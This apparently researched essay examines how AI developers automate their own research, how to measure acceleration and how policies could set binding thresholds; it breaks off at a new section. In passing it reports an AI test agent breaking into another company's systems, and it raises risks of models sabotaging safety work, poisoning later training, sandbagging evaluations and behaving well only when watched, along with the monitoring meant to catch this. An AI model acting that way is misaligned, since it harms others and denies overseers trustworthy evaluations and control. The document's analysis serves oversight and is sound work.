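# Policies for automating AI research, and how to make them binding

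## What automating AI research means and why it might need its own rules

Automating AI research means using AI systems to develop AI, which includes writing code, running experiments, choosing research directions and training new models. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could design even better machines. Today the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, use their best models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with researchers, company staff and officials in July 2025. It adds that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed a person.

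### What AI does at each stage

Building a model roughly means starting with an idea, writing code, running experiments, doing a large training run and evaluating the result. Much of the public detail about these stages comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and should be read with some caution. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public when it released its main account, and Scientific American noted that it was calling for brakes in a race in which it remains a front-runner.

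People still supply most of the ideas, at least the large ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also tested models' judgement in the middle of a project. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. That figure overstates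 the models' judgement, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Coding has changed the most. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. People set the goal and review the results. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers must check the code line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work.

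Claude may already be better than the people it works for at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results do not mean that real training runs go 52 times faster.

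The public evidence on automating the training run itself is mostly anecdotal. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the faulty setting in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. A company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Toner and colleagues list allocating computing power as one of research scientists' tasks, along with designing benchmarks and deciding which ideas to prioritize.

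Evaluation is already partly automated. Developers use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade other models' answers, work that once needed human judgement. Humans still largely decide which results to trust.

### Partial automation and recursive self-improvement

All of this is partial automation. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round. In its full form, no human takes part. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but it also states that the industry has yet to achieve the full form and that humans still select research goals.

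A scale from the research group Epoch AI rates automation from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic placed 26% of its research and development at level 4 in August 2026, where Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, meaning that Claude at least does large chunks under close direction. No measured area had reached level 5.

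### Risks from handing over the work

Delegating AI research to AI systems would be risky even if it didn't speed the research up. A model that writes most of the code can make errors that nobody catches. It might also do damage on purpose if it is misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals its developers did not intend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the examples of AI systems sabotaging safety experiments or poisoning later training. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

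People could read only a tiny fraction of what automated researchers write. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens (word fragments) per second, would write about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would get through about 10^8 words a day, or roughly one part in ten thousand. The estimate is generous in assuming that agents write almost without pause, but even if they wrote a hundredth as much, the readers would see only about 1% of it. Ten thousand agents is a realistic number, since Anthropic had around 30,000 doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and that about 50 of those reach a human.

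Managers don't read everything that human staff write, but an AI system now filters what they see, so trust in the research depends on trust in that system. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds go well.

### Risks from speed

If delegation also accelerates progress, everyone has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. In Lermen's simplest model, the rate of improvement is proportional to current research capability, dC/dt = kC, which gives exponential growth. That alone proves little, because AI already grows exponentially. The computing power available for AI doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7). Automation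 could shorten that doubling time because AI researchers, unlike human staff, would get faster and more capable with each round of improvement.

Safeguards may not keep up if, as Lermen argues, capability research is easier to automate than alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. An automated researcher can optimise its score on a coding benchmark, but nobody has a good score for honesty, and a model that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being tested. Data from Anthropic offers slight evidence the other way. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all of the company's AI research, but about 12% of the computing power for the AI-driven part. These shares don't measure how much the work improved safety.

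Faster AI research could also concentrate power. A company whose models accelerate its own research might get ahead of its rivals and of any government trying to supervise it, while its best systems remain out of public view. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects.

### The case for expecting less

Many experts doubt that automating AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that do not speed up limit the pace of the whole process. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly but people took as long as before to do the last tenth, research would go at most ten times faster. Anthropic has met a mild form of this problem, with human code review as its new bottleneck. Another reason is that each round of automation may yield too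 little progress to drive the next, so that capabilities level off early. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

The most likely bottlenecks are computing power, the experiments that consume it, and judgement. A lab with many good ideas still has to wait for chips to test them. Der Spiegel reports sceptics' argument that an AI system that cannot tell whether its own invention is any good may come to a halt after the first loop. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which models are now good at.

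Evidence may not settle this in time. Toner and colleagues found that each camp can explain away the other's data, since one observer may see a bottleneck as permanent while another expects its removal to speed up research next year. A tenfold acceleration would strain every existing safeguard, so the expectation of bottlenecks seems to be a weaker argument against having rules than it sounds. But the sceptics do seem to have a strong argument about what the rules should measure. A rule triggered by actual acceleration would restrict little if the acceleration never arrives, while one triggered by the share of code AI writes would already be restricting work that may be harmless.

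### What 25 researchers said

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* is the best source on opinion inside the field. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

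Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Seventeen described much the same path, from coding assistants to systems that run whole research cycles on their own. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automation amplifies every other AI risk. In 17 interviews, people feared that institutions would fall behind.

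The participants disagreed about how hard the path is. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that need a conceptual breakthrough. Participants also disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments when crossed. One thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it represents; another called verification "a nightmare". According to the abstract, almost all favoured transparency measures, but in the body of the paper only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

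The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Ten participants came through personal networks and referrals, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers that also funded the study. Only one author coded the transcripts by hand, and Claude sorted participants into camps for the charts. The interviews are also a year old, and the field changes quickly. They are weak evidence of how common each view is in the field, though they are good evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive.

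### Why rules at the point of release come too late

Many safety checks apply when a company releases a model to the public. For automated research, that is too late, because developers often use a new model internally first. Anthropic's productivity charts, for example, list Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release. By the time a model is released, it may already have written code or produced training data for its successor, and any flaw it passed on would be in place before the public used the model.

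The gap could widen. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for models "increasingly reserved" for internal use. The main reasons interviewees gave for keeping models internal were that release helps competitors and that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. But developers need revenue, and interviewees mentioned financial pressure to release models in ten transcripts.

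AI systems can cause harm before they are released as products. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused some model training after it found out, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Because the break-in happened during a test, it provides little evidence about whether AI speeds up research. But testing is a routine stage of research, and a rule about public release would not have applied to it.

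### The rules that exist

Most developers have a frontier safety policy, a published document that ties safeguards to capability levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best-known examples. Many of the commitments in these documents are voluntary, meaning that no law requires the company to make them.

"Responsible automation policy" is a convenient name for a developer's written rules on how far, how fast and under what safeguards it will automate its own research. These rules are spread across safety policies, essays and announcements. For example, Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has a section on automated research, with an early warning threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but finds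 it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of internal risk teams is in a separate document, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic comes closest to promising to stop in the June essay, where it writes that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

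## Measuring automation and choosing the thresholds

A responsible automation policy has to name what it measures before it can set a meaningful limit on "automation", because measures of the same company can give very different impressions without contradicting each other. In 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged and led about a quarter of its research. Staff guessed that AI made them 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved about twice as fast as before.

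### Share of code and share of research

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest of these to track, because a company's records already show where most changes came from. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited. Even an audited share would reveal little about whether research was going faster. The share also has little room left to rise, since a company at 80% can add only 20 percentage points, however much more its AI systems do. A company could also easily game the measure, by counting bulky test files to raise the share before selling stock, or by counting every line that an engineer touched as human work to lower it once a threshold applied.

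The volume of code is slightly more informative. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code overstates the gain in productivity. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if a line of code is still as good and as concise as one from before 2025, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. That condition may not hold, because AI systems could easily be writing longer code to do the same job. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude has checked his mathematics. Anthropic points out that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which is a reasonable defence of the figure for now but would be a weaker one if a policy attached consequences to the count.

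Anthropic's automation index, its rating of its own research on Epoch AI's scale, comes closer to what a policy needs to track. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% six months later. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so their errors in judgement could carry over into the index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Half a year of data from a new index can't support much confidence in those dates.

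The larger problem is that the index measures how independently AI works rather than how fast research moves. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly accelerates research by assisting people, so a company could double its pace while AI led almost no tasks. AI could also lead most tasks without speeding up research, if the results waited weeks for human review. If a policy set its limit at level 5, where no human takes part, a company could stay below it by having someone glance at each result.

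OpenAI has used job titles as milestones. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The next milestone is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI's claim to be "making strong progress" towards it. Job titles are easy for outsiders to understand but hard to test, since interns differ widely in skill and in how much help they need.

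### Length of task

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. An evaluator can measure it before staff start using a new model. Any acceleration in research only becomes visible afterwards, so the time horizon gives earlier warning.

Whether a model crosses a time-horizon threshold can depend on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model at 50% success, but 27 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 would therefore have exceeded a four-hour threshold at 50% success, but fallen short of it by a factor of about nine at 80%. The upper bound on the 50% figure was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data.

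Newer models are too capable for the test, and by May 2026 METR regarded readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried to work around this for Claude Mythos Preview by converting its gain on a capability index into doublings of task length. Starting from about 12 hours for the previous model, 2.86 doublings gives 87 hours (12 × 2^2.86). A policy could hardly treat that figure as a reading, because it is extrapolated from a different measure. Anthropic has the same problem with its internal tests. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in its own assessment of research speed because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements.

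A developer can raise a model's measured horizon by training it on tasks similar to those in the test. If a higher horizon would bring restrictions, the developer can lower it by giving the model fewer attempts or less computing power during the test. The model might also underperform deliberately. A threshold based on task length therefore needs rules for how hard the evaluator must try to get the model's best performance.

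### What staff believe

A company can easily ask its researchers every month how much faster AI makes them, but people are bad at judging this. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes an experiment that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers estimated that AI had made them 20% more productive, but it had slowed them down by 19%.

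That slowdown is out of date, but METR has struggled to replace the experiment. METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that more recent models do materially speed developers up. It also called the method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study, and said the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested. As AI tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, so the best way of checking staff estimates is getting harder to use.

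Estimates also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. People may use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, which would increase their speed more than the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

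A claim of a fourfold gain is similarly ambiguous. Under the strict meaning in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without them, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help that much. Many employees who answer "four" probably mean something narrower.

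Anthropic has relied on surveys in its formal risk assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the survey results gave little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

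Staff who know that a high answer would restrict their work have a reason to give a low one, and staff who hold shares may have a reason to give a high one. Surveys are probably most useful for tracking trends. Respondents to METR's May survey, answering a question with the same wording for each date, put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Even if the levels are wrong, a sudden jump in answers to an unchanged question would be a good reason to investigate.

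### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct measure is the acceleration factor, the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a chosen earlier period. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best public attempt to estimate it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

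Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, computing power by type of training, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal documents about autonomous research. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR relied on these records and the interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

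The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, the scores rise about as much in one year as they previously would have in two.

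Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. The unreleased models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-off jump. Someone working only from public releases would have had a weaker case for acceleration.

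METR's overall judgement also drew on the interviews and on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

#### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Its subjective best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it believes other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Brinsa recounts that one researcher used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement and now tries far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup.

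New methods can also speed up progress without automating research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A policy aimed at automation should exclude a jump like that, but one meant to keep up with dangerous capabilities might include it, because a dangerous capability that arrives early leaves the same time to respond whatever the cause.

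In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average employee using the best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the figure from a few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5. METR gave very little weight to this number, the most dramatic in the study. Even if individual gains are this large, they are compatible with the company's productivity only doubling if computing power remains a bottleneck.

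#### How solid the 1.9 is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

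Which tests an index includes also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's because he thinks agentic coding matters more for a feedback loop. That seems right for this purpose, but a company could change its acceleration factor by changing the mix of tests, or inflate it by training towards them.

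METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. But automating more research tasks could speed progress up further. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it was not confident in its final view.

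Readers cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's private version ran to about 100 pages. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a problem for any policy based on an acceleration factor, because the evidence that would best explain a reading may also be the evidence that a company has most reason to keep secret.

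Even so, the study is much better evidence than a staff survey, and its result was surprising. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research in their frontier safety policies. They revise these policies often, so drafters who borrow from one should note which version they used.

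The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. A higher threshold was for "dramatic acceleration", defined as making two years of progress in one year, based on the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also refers to a factor of two, but according to Benzinga, the company compares the speed of its research with how fast the same work would go without AI, rather than with the pace of past progress.

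OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively. It meets that test either by being a superhuman research-scientist agent or by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

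The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a capability level for AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. A separate level covers a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms.

Thresholds based on replacing people can miss acceleration from AI that assists them, as happened in the METR study. Anthropic's models seem to have contributed to a doubling of the company's pace mainly as assistants, without replacing whole teams. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR had already objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Thresholds based on speed would capture this acceleration, but each company uses a different baseline, and none matches METR's, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025.

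People who read the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether a company has crossed a line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already appeared to have been crossed. In its formal review, METR made a claim only about the early warning threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands under its policy.

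### Does OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

The main objection to OpenAI's speed test is that most of the danger would already have arrived by the time a company could confirm that the test had been met. OpenAI's framework gives four weeks as an example of the accelerated time for one generation, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, by the time the condition was met. Each generation could have helped to build the next.

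Measurement would add to the delay. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, and at five times the old speed, that is enough time for about as much progress as a year used to bring. Even with a year of data from after the change in trend, METR got an interval whose upper bound was nearly twice its lower bound. Three months of data would normally give a less certain answer, although a fivefold change should be easier to detect than a twofold one.

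There is a decent case for OpenAI's wording. At Critical, the framework would have OpenAI halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and requiring the speed to last for months prevents one lucky model from triggering that halt. OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator and the superhuman research scientist a leading one, and meeting either is enough. But the framework does not state how OpenAI would recognise a superhuman research scientist, and OpenAI would decide whether its own model qualified. Without a concrete version of that test, outsiders could hope to apply only the speed test.

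The speed test also misses large speedups that fall below it. A company could work at four times its 2024 pace for a year, making four years of progress at the old rate, without meeting the condition. The High threshold covers some of that gap, but it requires comparing a model with an imagined human assistant. The objection to using the speed test to trigger a halt seems mostly right. The test is more useful for confirming that a company should have acted earlier.

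### A worked example

Suppose a policy sets a limit of 2, and the only evidence is METR's estimate of 1.9. The total rate is below the limit, but a policy on automation might count only the part of the increase that AI caused. The rate of progress has risen by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its part is 0.72, and the AI-attributable factor is 1.72. At the ends of the confidence interval, the factor would be 1.40 and 2.44.

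A third definition, closer to the comparison in Anthropic's August report, divides the current rate by the rate the company would have today without AI. If the other causes added 0.18, the rate without AI would be 1.18, and the current rate of 1.9 divided by 1.18 is 1.61.

| METR's estimate | Total factor | Old rate plus AI's part | Rate with AI ÷ rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
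| Central | 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| High end | 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.06 |

All three central figures are below 2 and all three high ends are above it, so we can't tell from this evidence whether Anthropic has crossed a 2x threshold. Anthropic would also cross the threshold at different times under the three definitions. If AI's share stays at 80%, the total factor would need to reach 2.0 under the first definition, 2.25 under the second and about 2.67 under the third.

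The share attributed to AI is itself a guess. METR's firmer claim is that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. A share of 50% would reduce the central AI-attributable factor to 1.45, while 100% would raise it to 1.9. A company that wanted to stay under its limit could argue that hiring or a new training method caused more of the acceleration, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. Using the total factor would avoid that argument, but it would also restrict some progress that had nothing to do with automation.

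None of these readings comes close to a 5x threshold, and even the 3 that METR would not have been surprised by is well short. The choice of definition matters more at this threshold. The total factor would have to reach 6 before the AI-attributable factor reached 5. Under the comparison with a world without AI, a company whose AI share stayed at 80% could never reach 5, because the other causes of acceleration would grow along with the total. The share would presumably rise as automation increased, but a drafter who chose the comparison with a world without AI and didn't do the arithmetic might write a limit that almost nothing could trigger.

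The baseline can change the answer just as much. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter faster, the total factor falls from 1.9 to 1.52. If the policy instead used a baseline from before reasoning models, when the pace was (say) two thirds of METR's baseline, the factor rises to 2.85. These adjustments are hypothetical, but a company and its critics could reasonably argue about both. A moving baseline, such as "the previous year", is probably the worst option. A company that doubled its pace and stayed there would show a factor of 2 for a year and then return to 1, even though it was still moving twice as fast as when it wrote the policy.

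### Margins and uncertain readings

The August Risk Report shows what can happen when an estimate is near a limit. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

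"Less than two" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best estimate, but a poor guide to how close the company was to the threshold. A policy based only on whether a measurement is above or below a threshold will keep leading to such summaries. Requiring the company to publish the estimate with its range would help.

The policy also needs to set the burden of proof. A threshold could count as crossed once the upper end of the interval reaches it, or only once the lower end does. If future intervals are proportionally as wide as METR's, the first rule would trigger a 2x limit at a central estimate of about 1.36 (2 × 1.9/2.8), and Anthropic would already be well past that. The second rule would trigger it at about 2.5 (2 × 1.9/1.5). For a 5x threshold, the figures are about 3.4 and 6.3. The choice of rule could therefore matter more than whether the threshold is 2x or 2.5x.

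Acting on the upper end will cause false alarms, which are tolerable if the first response is minor, such as a new measurement within a month or a review by someone outside the research teams. They are harder to justify if the response is to stop a large training run, so it seems reasonable to require a central estimate above the limit or agreement between several kinds of evidence before doing that. Setting the minor response at a lower factor than the more disruptive one gives the company a margin, which should be large enough to cover progress made while people are still measuring.

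Other measures can help determine when to re-estimate the acceleration factor. If task length jumps on a newly trained model, or the share of research that AI leads jumps, the company could be required to make a new estimate before staff use the model widely. Neither jump would have to trigger a restriction by itself, so the company would have less incentive to game these measures. A company could also add a measure that does not depend on a mix of benchmarks, such as perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing a threshold on perplexity.

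Finally, a policy needs a rule for when there is no usable reading, because tests saturate, companies change their indexes, and some evidence will be too sensitive to share. If a missing reading counts as a low one, a company has a reason to let its tests go out of date. It would be safer to treat the threshold as crossed until the company produces a new estimate. It would also be safer to require a company that switches indexes to run the old and new ones side by side and recalculate the baseline on both.

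## Rules for keeping automated research understood, safe and secure

A threshold is useful only if the policy attaches duties to it, and some of those duties take years to prepare for. A two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government produced a short list of these duties, which researchers at Chinese and Western institutions wrote up.

### The "bare minimum" of 2025

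*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two thresholds and four measures that developers should have ready before reaching those thresholds. In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a red line under which no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not specify what counts as approval.

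A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their models, test them and judge whether they are safe. They should also have tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

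Anthropic may already be at this threshold. If METR's central estimates are right, the company's models improve about 1.61 times as fast as they would without AI, so giving up AI would slow progress by roughly 38% (1 − 1/1.61). Whether that meets the threshold depends on how much losing half the staff would slow progress, which nobody has measured. The slowdown would be 50% if progress were proportional to headcount, but less if computing power is the main bottleneck.

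AI crosses Threshold Two when agents could quickly improve themselves or other systems to the point of causing tens of millions of deaths or disrupting key government institutions. "Quickly" means within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross this threshold. Before it does, developers should have a practice of rapidly telling their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including those from models used only internally. They should also be able to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and AI systems from stealing critical software.

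The paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A company whose policy used the thresholds as triggers would start preparing too late.

Companies have adopted the four measures unevenly, and have probably gone furthest in monitoring agents. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI monitors internal use of its coding agent Codex and all frontier runs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour among the things OpenAI monitors for. These overlap with misuse of computing power but don't fully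 cover it.

Staff understanding of automated research seems to be getting worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A company can disclose only the risks it has assessed, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends its assessments to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight. The security changes OpenAI has announced since July 2026 mostly confine its own models, so they are weak evidence about whether it could keep out a hostile state.

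### Human approval of major decisions

A rule requiring human approval has to list the decisions it covers. A sensible list would include starting a large training run, letting a new model do research, widening agents' permissions and changing the systems that monitor agents. Companies already have bodies that could make these decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) mentions Google DeepMind's safety councils, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and, for high-risk cases, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust.

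A signed approval is poor evidence of oversight. A person approves the outputs of the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of "leads" doesn't require that person to understand them. Better evidence would be a record of what the approver read, which objections they heard and what would have made them refuse. Keeping this record takes senior people's time and delays some work. The rule has probably failed if approvals arrive within minutes of the request, or if nobody has refused anything in a year.

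### Records of what AI systems changed and why

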